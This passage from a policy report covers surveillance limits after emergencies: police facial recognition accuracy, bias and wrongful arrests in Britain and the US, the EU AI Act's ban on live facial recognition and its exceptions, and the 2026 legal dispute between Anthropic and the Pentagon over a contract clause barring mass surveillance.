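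This is one reason the pandemic left less surveillance behind than the attacks of 2001 did. Another is that health ministries had no use for contact lists once tracing ended, whereas the NSA would always have foreign threats to look for. The pandemic systems were also far more visible. Hundreds of thousands of Israelis knew from experience that the Shin Bet's system made mistakes, and they could appeal, whereas the NSA sent people no text message when it collected their phone records. Governments could also track the course of the pandemic through daily infection counts, while the absence of a terrorist attack can mean either that the danger has passed or that surveillance is working. Surveys by Alsan and colleagues found that fear did make people more willing to accept tracking, but in most countries officials built tools that could not easily be kept in use after the fear passed.

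Some democracies may have given up phone tracking only because the tools worked poorly. That could explain Australia's decision, and perhaps Israel's decision to drop the Omicron tracing, but not the closure of the English and Welsh app, which had the strongest evidence of success. Surveillance programmes also don't normally end because they are useless. The American phone records programme produced very little and still ran for about 14 years, because few people were in a position to know how little it produced.

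A better version of the objection is that phone tracking lost its purpose. By 2022 vaccines had made infection less dangerous, and Omicron was spreading too fast for contact tracers to keep up. Few governments had to decide whether to give up tracking while it still worked and the threat was still serious. Israel's government faced that choice in the winter of 2020, and it renewed its tracking power every three weeks until a court restricted it.

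## Police facial recognition in the United States and Britain

Most phone tracking ended with the pandemic, but police use facial recognition mainly against crime, which is a permanent problem. American cities and states began banning police use of the technology in 2019, and some reversed their bans within three years as murders rose. In Britain, the Court of Appeal ruled one force's use of it unlawful in 2020. British police now scan several million faces a year, though Parliament has still not passed a law specifically to govern this.

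### How a face becomes a match

Facial recognition software finds a face in a picture and converts it into a face template, a list of numbers that describes the face. Developers train the software to produce similar templates for pictures of the same person and different templates for pictures of different people. Comparing two templates gives a similarity score. On the system used by London's Metropolitan Police (the Met), the score runs from 0 to 1. A pair of faces scoring 0.64 is more alike than a pair scoring 0.6, but the score does not mean there is a 64% chance that the two faces belong to the same person. The police choose a threshold, and the system reports any pair that scores above it.

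Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of photographs of people the police are looking for. When the system finds a possible match, it alerts nearby officers, who look at the two pictures and decide whether to stop the person. Retrospective facial recognition searches a database for faces similar to one in a stored image, such as a frame from a shop's camera. British police can search more than 19 million custody photographs this way.

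A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but lets more wanted people pass unnoticed. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the live facial recognition software of the Met and South Wales Police in 2023. At a threshold of 0.6 and with 10,000 people on the watchlist, the software recognised 89% of the volunteers who were on the list and wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 6,000. With 1,000 people on the list, it wrongly flagged one in 60,000, because each face was compared with a tenth as many people.

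### How many alerts are wrong

Even accurate software can produce mostly false alerts if very few of the people it scans are wanted. The entries in the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) add up to about 4.65 million faces in 295 deployments between 6 January and 16 October. The cameras raised about 2,880 alerts, and the Met confirmed 17 of them as false. A correct alert therefore came about once in every 1,600 faces. With the same crowd and the same correct alerts, the false ones would depend on the error rate as follows:

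- one innocent person in 100 flagged: 46,500 false alerts, or 94% of all alerts
- one in 6,000, the laboratory's figure at a threshold of 0.6: 775 false alerts, or 21%
- one in about 270,000, the Met's own record: 17 false alerts, or 0.6%

Software that is right about 99% of innocent people would be useless on a shopping street, because it would wrongly flag one in every hundred of them. London's Metropolitan Police now sets the match threshold at 0.64 for every deployment. South West Londoner's *Live facial recognition* reports that the share of the force's alerts that were false fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025.

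| | 2025 | 6 January to 16 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | More than 3.5 million | About 4.65 million |
| Alerts | About 2,140 | About 2,880 |
| False alerts | 12 | 17 |
| Arrests | 1,010 | About 1,500 |

The number of alerts for 2025 is calculated from the 12 false alerts and their share of the total. The force's last annual report covers a slightly different year, to September 2025. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests that year and ten false alerts from more than three million faces, a false alert rate of 0.0003%. That is a percentage of everyone who walked past. For someone officers have just stopped, the share of alerts that are wrong matters more, and it is about 1,600 times higher, though still below one in 100.

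The record cannot show how many people on the watchlist walked past without an alert. In 2026 about half of the alerts led to an arrest. Some of the others correctly identified people, such as registered sex offenders, whom officers stop to check for compliance with court conditions.

### Errors between groups, and wrongful arrests

Eight of the ten people whom the Met's cameras wrongly flagged in the year to September 2025 were black, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The Met called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether it is significant depends on the racial makeup of the crowds, which the Met does not record. Black people made up 13.5% of London's population in the 2021 census. If the crowds had matched that share, the chance of eight or more of ten random errors involving black people would be about four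 in a million. The vans often go to districts with larger black populations, but even if 40% of passers-by were black, the chance would be only about 1%. On this simple test, the imbalance would be statistically insignificant only if roughly half of passers-by were black. Biased software is one possible explanation. Another is that watchlists may contain a disproportionate number of black people, which would give a black passer-by more chances of resembling someone on them.

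The evidence of bias is much stronger for retrospective searches. The National Physical Laboratory tested the software behind the national custody database by searching for people who weren't in the test database. At one setting, the searches returned a false match 0.04% of the time for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for black people. The rate for black women was 9.9%, which a member of the House of Lords called "a civil rights issue" (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026).

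Police chiefs had learned of the bias in 2024 and raised the threshold to reduce it. The share of searches that produced a possible match then fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and within weeks the chiefs lowered the threshold again. The threshold was a software setting that the police could change without asking anybody. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, says it has tested an unbiased replacement that forces can start using in 2027.

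The Met says it has never arrested anyone because of a false live alert. But one such alert led its officers to stop Shaun Thompson, a black community worker who tries to keep young people away from knives, near London Bridge in 2024. They held him for more than 20 minutes and threatened to arrest him, although he showed them identity documents. Mistakes in retrospective searches have led to arrests. In January 2026 British police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer in Southampton, over a burglary in Milton Keynes, a town he said he had never visited, and held him for nearly ten hours.

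Most of the documented wrongful arrests involving facial recognition took place in the United States. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family in 2020 over stolen watches and held him for about 30 hours. In 2022 Randal Reid spent nearly a week in a Georgia jail over thefts in Louisiana, where he had never been. In 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, over a carjacking. Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, spent more than five months in jail in 2025 over bank fraud in North Dakota, until bank records showed that she had been at home. By early 2025 the *Washington Post* had found at least eight such arrests. The real number is probably higher, because police often do not tell defendants that facial recognition was used to identify them.

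The same mistake recurs in several of these cases. A search of millions of photographs can easily return an innocent person who looks like the culprit. Detectives then put that person's photograph in a line-up, and a witness picks it out because of the resemblance. The identification only repeats the original match, though it looks like separate evidence. In 2024 Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit by agreeing that its officers would no longer arrest anyone based solely on a facial recognition result, or on a line-up based only on one.

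### American bans and retreats

In May 2019, San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its agencies, including the police, from using facial recognition, when its board of supervisors voted eight to one for the measure. Somerville, Oakland and Berkeley followed that year. Boston, New Orleans and Portland, Oregon, did so in 2020, after the police killing of George Floyd and the news of Williams's arrest. Minneapolis and the state of Virginia followed in 2021.

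A city's ban applies to its own agencies, but the *Washington Post* reported in 2024 that San Francisco officers had asked other police forces to run facial recognition searches for them at least five times. A 2019 California law barred facial recognition on police body cameras for three years, but the legislature let it expire at the start of 2023.

Virginia's legislature voted unanimously in 2021 to bar local police from using facial recognition without its express permission. A year later it allowed police to use the technology for a list of purposes, such as identifying a suspect or a dead body, but not to track people live in public. The software must be at least 98% accurate for every demographic group in federal tests, and a match alone cannot justify an arrest. The initial ban thus led to conditions that few other American states impose.

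Murders in New Orleans rose from about 120 in 2019 to 218 in 2021, while the police were losing officers, and the mayor asked the city council to lift its ban on police facial recognition. In July 2022 the council voted four to two to allow its use for violent crimes. Politico later examined the city's records for the first ten months or so. The police had sent 19 requests, nearly all for black suspects, and the searches had contributed to one arrest. About half of the few matches were wrong.

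The New Orleans council had permitted searches with a still image. But from 2023 a private group called Project NOLA ran its own network of cameras that compared passers-by with a watchlist and sent alerts to officers' phones. The police superintendent halted the automatic alerts in April 2025, while the *Washington Post* was investigating them. By then murders had fallen back to about their 2019 level, and the council's permission remained in force.

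Supporters of these reversals cited murder, robbery and understaffed police forces, and apparently did not mention foreign rivals. Better software and lobbying by its makers also helped bring the reversals about. Rising crime was not enough by itself, since Portland kept its ban despite record numbers of murders in 2021 and 2022.

### Immigration officers' phones

None of these bans binds the federal government. In 2025 immigration officers began using Mobile Fortify, a phone app that photographs a person's face and compares it with government databases, including the pictures border officers take of travellers. According to an internal document published by the news site 404 Media, people cannot refuse the scan, and the government keeps the photographs for 15 years, even those of American citizens.

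A 2023 directive of the Department of Homeland Security, which runs the immigration agencies, forbade officers to act against anyone based on a face match alone. The directive disappeared from the department's website in 2025. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees the department, said officials had told his staff that they treated a match in the app as definitive and that an officer could disregard a birth certificate. That leaves little protection against a false match. In one case that 404 Media described, the app gave two different wrong names for the same woman.

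Illinois and Chicago sued the department in January 2026. They say officers have used the app more than 100,000 times, and argue that the laws on recording travellers' faces at the border do not authorise scans on city streets. The Supreme Court's geofence ruling of June 2026 may help challengers, because the justices treated obtaining even a brief record of someone's location as a search. But a face scan reveals who a person is, not where they have been, and officers have long been allowed to look at faces in public. The app is a response to illegal immigration, and here too the government did not ask legislators for a new power.

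### Votes against licence-plate cameras

A licence-plate reader photographs every passing vehicle and records the plate, the time and the place. Police can look up where a car has been, or get an alert when a car on a watch list passes. Flock Safety, the best-known American supplier, also lets police forces search one another's cameras, so an officer a thousand miles away can use a camera that a town bought to catch car thieves. In 2025 reporters found that local officers had run searches for immigration agents, and that a sheriff's office in Texas had searched the national network for a woman who had had an abortion.

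The city council of Santa Cruz, California, voted six to one in January 2026 to end its Flock contract. Nearby Mountain View did the same in February, after its police learned that federal agencies had searched its data without the city's permission. Crow's Nest, a daily digest of surveillance news, reports in *UK police deployed live facial recognition* (2026) that police in Plymouth unplugged their Flock cameras after the council voted to end the contract. Another issue, *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026), reports that the executive of Ulster County, New York, barred county agencies from deploying the cameras. It also links to a report that an intelligence-sharing centre in Orange County had told police to monitor people who opposed Flock.

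These decisions show that democracies can still give up a surveillance tool after using it. But they are few compared with the thousands of communities where Flock says it operates, and a refusal may not last. Denver's council unanimously rejected a contract in 2025, but the mayor kept the cameras running by extending it in a form that needed no vote. Murder had also fallen sharply across the country since 2022, so it is hard to tell whether councils acted because people feared crime less or because they distrusted the federal government more. Distrust seems the likelier reason, since the votes followed the reports about immigration searches. In that respect, the councils' votes resemble the Democrats' votes on Section 702 in June.

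### The Bridges ruling

South Wales Police scanned Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, on a shopping street in Cardiff in 2017 and again at a protest in 2018. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour. The court found that the force's rules gave individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras. The force had also failed to assess the risks to privacy properly, and had never checked whether the software worked less well for women or ethnic minorities. However, the judges did not consider the intrusion on Bridges disproportionate to the benefit.

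In *Bridges*, the court objected to the looseness of the rules, not to scanning crowds, so the force could fix every fault by writing better documents. This made the ruling one of the easiest refusals in this history to satisfy. The force did not appeal, and national police guidance on live use followed in 2022. By February 2026 ten forces owned live systems, according to Big Brother Watch's *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026). In July, during a Lords session on counterterrorism, a minister said the government was spending more than £11 million on 40 new live units (Westminster Brief's *Counterterrorism* (2026)).

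Thompson and Silkie Carlo, director of the privacy campaign group Big Brother Watch, then challenged the Met, arguing that its policy still let officers deploy the cameras almost anywhere. The High Court ruled for the police in 2026. In the force's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, its commissioner, Mark Rowley, called the judgment a victory for public safety.

The Met's records suggest that Thompson and Carlo made a valid point about the watchlist, regardless of what the law requires. It held between about 15,000 and 19,000 people at every deployment in 2026, from Brixton to Richmond. A list that hardly changes from place to place looks like a list of people wanted across London rather than people officers expect to find on a particular street.

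The Metropolitan Police put facial recognition cameras near the grounds for the football match between Arsenal and Chelsea on 6 September, and on supporters' routes for Millwall against West Ham on 19 September. The watchlists held about 18,500 people, as many as those used on an ordinary shopping street that month, so they cannot have been limited to known hooligans. The cameras scanned about 17,700 faces at the two matches and raised 12 alerts, which led to three arrests.

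### The case for the cameras

The police have good evidence that live facial recognition finds wanted people. At the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2026, the cameras scanned about 293,000 faces in two days and led to 129 arrests, up from 61 the previous year, with one false alert. Sussex Police reported 61 alerts from 180,000 faces, all correct, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. One man on the Metropolitan Police's watchlist, a 73-year-old sex offender, was found with a six-year-old girl in breach of a court order.

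It is much less clear whether the cameras reduce crime. From October 2025 to March 2026 the Met tested fixed cameras on street furniture in Croydon, south London, instead of cameras on vans. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports that the cameras scanned 470,000 faces and produced one false alert. The trial led to 173 arrests, and recorded crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the year before. Offences against women and girls fell by 21%.

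The Metropolitan Police (the Met) picked Croydon partly for its high crime rate, and places chosen at a bad moment tend to improve anyway. It published no comparison with a similar area that had no cameras. Its *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* implies that the cameras ran for only about 100 hours in six months, since 173 arrests at 35 minutes each come to 101 hours. Removing 173 wanted people from one town centre could plausibly have reduced crime there, but the figures can't separate the effect of those arrests from everything else that changed. The same problem applies to the Met's claim that the technology contributed to London's record low murder rate.

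By June 2026 a trial at London stations by the British Transport Police, which polices the railways, had scanned more than 330,000 faces and produced one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). Carter (2026), in *Fraser Sampson questions British Transport Police Facial Recognition In London trial*, reports that the trial ended with no arrests after scanning more than half a million faces. At the Met's rate of one arrest for every 3,100 faces, there would have been about 160. The most likely explanation is that the watchlist was much shorter. If so, the usefulness of live facial recognition depends on a long watchlist, which also increases the number of innocent people who resemble someone on it.

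### The case against them

Critics say that nearly everyone the cameras scan is innocent, and the figures support them. In 2026 the Met scanned about 3,100 people for each arrest. Big Brother Watch calculated that the first 1,000 or so arrests from the cameras made up 0.15% of all arrests in London over the period (Biometric Update's *London police mark 1000 arrests through live facial recognition*). It also objected that most of the people flagged in the year to September 2025 were not wanted for arrest (Big Brother Watch's *The Met Police's use of live facial recognition branded "chilling" by campaigners*). That was correct, though many were people whom a court had told the police to monitor, and in 2026 the share of flagged people who were arrested rose to just over half.

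Campaigners mainly object to the police checking the identity of everybody on a street, however accurately they do it, so counts of false alerts cannot settle the objection. A perfectly accurate system would, if anything, strengthen it, because the police could recognise anyone at a protest. Evidence that the cameras keep people away from protests or shopping streets would support the campaigners' case, but little is available.

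Opinion polls support both sides. The Met says that 85% of Londoners back the use of the cameras to keep them safe. *'Orwellian mass surveillance'* (Jaffer, 2026) reports a poll in which most Londoners had concerns, including about errors, racial bias and privacy. These views are compatible, since a person could want the cameras used under stricter rules.

### A law after the fact

The Home Office finally asked the public about such rules in December 2025. In response, Liberty asked for a short list of permitted purposes and for independent approval, modelled on the European Union's AI Act, which restricts live use by the police. The government announced its plans on 4 November 2026. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the Home Office promises a statutory code of practice, mandatory tests for bias and a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force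 from using the technology. A separate code would cover shops.

The law would also allow live use only where officers believe that wanted people could be present. With 18,000 names on the list, officers could believe this about almost any busy street in London. The announced measures do not include independent approval of each deployment, which Liberty wanted. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan, but in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) he asked how the government would define necessity and proportionality, and whether the watchdog would have enough money.

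The uses of live facial recognition are already expanding. The Home Office has sent live cameras to Westminster and Croydon in a campaign against knife crime. The day after the department announced the new safeguards, IBTimes UK's *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry* (2026) reported that it was considering using the cameras at transport hubs and public events to enforce immigration law. In the debate over policing, talk of competition refers to criminals. Rowley said in June that policing "will fail if it is not allowed to keep pace with criminals", according to Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026).

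London police plan to install fixed facial recognition cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. As in Croydon, officers will stand by to act on the alerts (SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026)). Cameras on Oxford Street are due to start scanning shoppers in December 2026. As of 17 November, the government had not put the bill containing new facial recognition rules before Parliament.

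## The European Union's ban on live facial recognition and its exceptions

Liberty used the European Union's AI Act as its model for regulating British police cameras. Since 2 February 2025 the Act has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, unless they have outside approval and are using it for one of three purposes. The European Parliament had voted for a ban with no exceptions in June 2023, but by that December the member states' governments had negotiated the exceptions back in.

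### How the exceptions returned

The European Commission drafts EU laws, which usually need the agreement of the elected Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit. The Commission's proposal of April 2021, which the research group AI-Regulation reproduced in *Facial Recognition* (2021), already combined a ban on live facial recognition with three exceptions. The Commission feared that live scanning would make people feel constantly watched and discourage them from demonstrating. It also thought that officers acting on an instant result would have little chance to correct a mistake.

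Parliament removed the exceptions. The centre-right European People's Party tried to restore them for finding missing people, preventing terrorist attacks and catching people wanted under a European arrest warrant. Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso (2023), in *MEPs endorse blanket ban on live facial recognition in public spaces*, reported that members voted 335 to 235 for the full ban. Members passed their version of the whole Act by 499 to 28. Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two members steering the bill, said they had also considered safety, since police could still search recorded footage after a serious crime if a judge agreed. Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso write that China's network of facial recognition cameras inevitably shaped the debate. To that extent, a rival's use of the technology counted against adopting it.

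Parliament's refusal never became law because the Council did not agree to it. The Council had unanimously adopted its own position in December 2022, which kept exceptions for the police. That position also excluded national security, defence and military uses from the Act, according to eucrim's *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act*. Late in the negotiations, Tudorache named the exemptions for law enforcement as one of three main obstacles to a deal (Biometric Update's *AI Act exemptions, cut-outs and broad mandates top issues*).

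*France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025), an investigation for the journalists' group Investigate Europe based on more than 100 internal documents, provides the best evidence of what individual governments wanted. In November 2022 France's representative said the exclusion of security and defence must stay "at all costs". Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria later supported the French position. A year later France argued that police should be able to search for people by visible signs of religious or political belief, such as a badge, if they were involved in violent extremism or posed a terrorist risk.

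France, Italy, Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia, Bulgaria and Hungary also wanted a longer list of crimes that could justify live scanning. Greece, where many migrants arrive, wanted any ban to exclude prisons and border zones. German officials pressed for looser limits too. *The Council's general approach on the AI Act provides for wide-ranging exemptions*, an article by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch republished by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, traces the German demands to the interior ministry. The minister at the time, Nancy Faeser, declined in 2023 to adopt Palantir's software for the federal police.

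The threats in these documents are terrorism, extremism, crime and irregular migration. The journalists report only one appeal to international competition, and it was commercial. France warned that companies might move to regions where fundamental rights "did not play a role". The journalists chose which passages to publish, so governments may have made other arguments in the same meetings.

The last round of talks ran from 6 to 8 December 2023. Spain, which chaired the Council, wanted a deal before the European elections and Hungary's turn as chair. An official who was present told journalists that the negotiators reached the prohibitions at six in the morning, after a night of talks.

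| | Commission, April 2021 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live police use in public places | Three exceptions | No exceptions | Three exceptions |
| Suspects police may look for | 32 types of crime, maximum sentence of at least three years | None | 16 types of crime, at least four years |
| Victims police may look for | Any specific potential victim of crime | None | Victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and missing persons |
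| Urgent use | Police may ask for approval during or after use | None | Police must ask within 24 hours |
| Police searches of recorded footage | Allowed, under rules for high-risk systems | Serious crimes only, with a judge's approval | Allowed under high-risk rules, with approval sought within 48 hours |
| Outside the Act | Military use | Military use | Military, defence and national security use |

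The final Act is stricter on police than the Commission's first draft but much looser on intelligence services. Parliament therefore probably won some limits on police through its vote, even though the exceptions returned.

### What a police force must do

The Act's term for live facial recognition is "real-time remote biometric identification", which also covers recognising people by their walk or voice. The definition includes short delays, so a force cannot escape the ban by waiting a few minutes before it runs the comparison. Article 5 permits live use only where it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

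- searching for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing persons
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is present or foreseeable
- finding or identifying a suspect in one of 16 types of crime, such as terrorism, murder or rape, that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in that country

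A lawful purpose is only the start. The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) adds these steps:

1. The country must pass a law that allows live use and specifies the purposes and crimes it covers. It must send the rules to the Commission within 30 days, and it may make them stricter than the Act. Without such a law, the police may not use live facial recognition at all.
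2. The police force must assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. In an emergency it can register later.
3. For each use, the force needs approval from a judge or an independent authority whose decision is binding. The approval must confine the use to what is strictly necessary in time, place and people.
4. In an emergency the force can start without approval but must ask for it within 24 hours. If the answer is no, officers must stop at once and delete the data and the results.
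5. The force must notify two regulators of each use, the data protection authority and the authority that enforces the AI Act. No one may take a decision that harms a person legally on the basis of a match alone.

The Metropolitan Police's use of live facial recognition in London would probably not meet the requirements of Article 5. The force uses a watchlist of thousands of people at every deployment, and no judge approves it. Article 5 allows live use only to "confirm the identity of the specifically targeted individual". The wording is awkward, because cameras have to check every passer-by to find one person, but it seems to rule out searching for anyone who happens to be wanted.

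The exception for terrorism is the loosest. Its phrase "genuine and foreseeable" resembles wording in the EU Court of Justice's 2020 ruling on data retention. As with that ruling, a government could stretch the phrase by arguing that another attack is always foreseeable, though it would have to persuade a judge each time.

Some scanning falls outside the ban. The Act's preamble says that public places do not include prisons or border control, which is close to what Greece had asked for. It also says that officers may still identify someone who refuses to give their name, or cannot prove it, during an identity check. A European version of Mobile Fortify, the app used by American immigration officers, could therefore be lawful if officers used it only on such people. Denmark is not bound by the ban, and Ireland is not bound where it has stayed out of EU rules on police cooperation. Article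 5 bans only the use of live systems, so companies may still sell them in the EU. Its other bans generally cover sales too.

### The exclusion of national security

Article 2 exempts AI systems from the Act where governments use them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever type of body carries out the work, including private contractors. The Act's main justification is that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. That argument concerns who has the power to legislate, so governments did not have to show that any particular threat required the exclusion.

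The Act does not require an intelligence service that scans faces in a railway station for national security purposes to get approval, register the system or notify a regulator. The Act bans building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet, but this ban does not cover services working exclusively on national security. The exemption matters in Germany, where the law of November 2026 lets the intelligence services match images biometrically against online material. National law still applies to them, so the German constitutional court may limit that power more than the AI Act does.

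The national security exclusion is narrower than some critics suggest. Maggiore and colleagues write that police with national security concerns could now freely scan climate protests. But under the Act's preamble, a system is covered if anyone also uses it for law enforcement. Article 5 treats preventing terrorist attacks as a police purpose that needs approval, so a police force would struggle to claim that a search for violent protesters was exclusively for national security.

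Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, told the journalists that the EU's Court of Justice interprets the national security exception very narrowly and expects governments to justify using it. However, the court's rulings on data retention concerned duties that governments had imposed on phone companies, so they may offer less protection when a state runs its own cameras.

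Even a narrow exclusion is hard to enforce because its use is secret. Tech Policy Press' *When national security becomes a shield for evading AI accountability* points out that governments often classify such programmes. If a service misused the exclusion, regulators might never know there was a system to inspect.

### Hungary and the Pride marches

In March 2025, about six weeks after the ban took effect, Hungary's parliament passed a law against Pride marches. The government used an accelerated procedure, and parliament voted within two days, without consultation (eucrim's *Hungary*). Anyone who attends a banned march risks a fine of up to €500, and the authorities may use facial recognition on people suspected of any petty offence, including attending. The government justified the restriction as child protection, not as a defence against terrorism or a foreign state.

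If the police scanned the marchers live, they would almost certainly break EU law. AlgorithmWatch argued that none of the exceptions covers the prosecution of misdemeanours, and an offence punished with a fine falls far below the four-year threshold. Brando Benifei, the other member who had steered the Act through Parliament, also called the plan a breach (Zsiros (2025), *Hungary's Gay Pride surveillance would breach the EU's AI Act*). A Commission spokesperson was more cautious, saying the plan's legality depended on whether the police used live or retrospective recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance*.

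The ban covers only live identification, so police could film a march, identify people in the footage a week later and send them fines. The Act's rules for retrospective searches forbid untargeted use with no link to a crime, but those rules had not yet taken effect in 2025. The marchers could still rely on the EU's data protection law for police and its Charter of Fundamental Rights, though these are less specific about facial recognition.

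The march in Budapest went ahead that June with a very large crowd, and the police then said they would not fine those who had attended. The law may still have kept other people at home, since those who marched risked being identified.

In September 2025, before another march in Pécs, three rights groups asked the Commission to start legal proceedings against Hungary. One of them, ECNL, argues in *Civil society urges the European Commission to uphold the AI Act* (2025) that the police powers violate both the Act and the Charter. The American group EFF complained that the Commission had not responded to calls for interim measures. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* reports no formal enforcement action over the Act's prohibitions, though a wiki is weak evidence of that.

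The response has been slow partly because national regulators enforce the ban, so Hungarian officials would have to act against the Hungarian police. The Commission can sue a government, but that usually takes years. The maximum fine for a prohibited practice, €35 million or 7% of annual turnover, may deter companies, but each country decides to what extent its own public bodies can be fined.

### The changes of July 2026

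In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a simplification law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows no change to the ban on live facial recognition or its exceptions. The amendments added bans on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent and on those that produce child sexual abuse material.

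However, the same law delayed the rules for high-risk systems, which cover police searches of recorded footage. An online guide, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, says the rules for this category will start 16 months late, in December 2027 instead of August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards, late preparations by national authorities and a heavier burden than expected. These reasons are administrative, and none refers to a threat.

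### An empty ban or a working limit

Critics such as Statewatch, a group that monitors European policing, say the bans exist largely in name. Statewatch's *EU's secretive "security AI" plans need critical, democratic scrutiny, says new report* refers to "supposed bans" whose exemptions leave police and migration authorities many options. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer, told Maggiore and colleagues that the exemptions would make little practical difference, because an exception to the Act does not override national constitutions. Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, replied in effect that national oversight usually begins after the harm is done, and that the people most affected are often the least able to complain.

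Those who see the ban as a working limit have the better argument on live scanning by police. Maggiore and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that governments would gain the power to track people in public within days, but a government must first pass a law to allow this for ordinary policing; British police needed no such law. The critics' argument is stronger on retrospective searches, where the main safeguards have not yet taken effect, and on national security, where the Act has no safeguards.

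Article 5 allows police to use live facial recognition only where national law authorises it, and it is not clear how many countries have passed such a law. That number matters more than the length of the list of exceptions. If most countries never pass one, the ban will be close to the one Parliament voted for, but if many do, its effect will depend on the judges who approve each use. Hungary's law could not authorise live scanning of a Pride march, because that is not one of the three purposes Article 5 permits.

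National regulators must report each year how many requests for live use judges and independent authorities decided, and the outcomes, and the Commission must publish annual reports based on those figures. A high approval rate would be as ambiguous as it was for British bulk warrants. The length of watchlists, the number of faces scanned and the share of urgent cases would be more revealing. If police searched recorded footage of crowds more often in countries that forbid live use, that would suggest that the ban changes the method of surveillance rather than the amount. The reports will not cover national security, so evidence about its use there would have to come from a court case, a parliamentary inquiry or a leak.

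## The 2026 dispute over surveillance limits in American military AI contracts

The European Union's legal limits on AI surveillance exempt national security. In the United States, one of the few explicit limits on the military's use of AI to monitor the population was a clause in a supplier's contract. Anthropic's contract let the Pentagon use its language model, Claude, but not for mass surveillance of Americans. In early 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop the clause and blacklisted the company when it refused.

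Both sides invoked rivalry with other states. In January Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, issued an AI strategy that described military AI as a race and ranked moving too slowly as a greater risk than using imperfect systems. A few weeks later Amodei opened his refusal, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), by saying that he believed deeply in using AI to defend democracies and "defeat our autocratic adversaries".

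### From a contract clause to two rulings

Anthropic's limits on the use of Claude caused no difficulty at first, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used a version built for national security work. Its terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. With both limits in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

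That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bars. The main events of 2026 were:

- 9 January: Hegseth orders officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.
- 24 February: He gives Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept.
- 26 February: Amodei refuses.
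- 27 February: President Trump tells all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announces that the company is a "supply chain risk" and forbids military contractors to do any business with it.
- 4 March: Anthropic receives the formal notice. It sues in two courts on 9 March.
- 26 March: Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco grants a preliminary injunction against the measures.
- 8 April: The federal appeals court in Washington, hearing the other case, declines to suspend the label.
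- 27 August: Lin gives final judgment for Anthropic.
- 25 September: The Washington court rules for the Pentagon, two to one.
- 13 October: Anthropic asks all the judges of that court to rehear the case.

The label comes from laws meant to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military systems, and no American company had received it before. Anthropic challenged it in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two such laws. Lin considered the one that defines the risk as an "adversary" sabotaging or subverting a system, and the Washington court considered a similar law from 2018.

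The Pentagon's main evidence before Lin was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. But neither side disputed that the company cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, or that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The government then argued that it could not trust a company so hostile in the press. Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its criticism, and had denied the company a fair process. She noted that on 4 March, two days after writing the memo, Michael had told Amodei by email that they were "very close" on contract language. Lin also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

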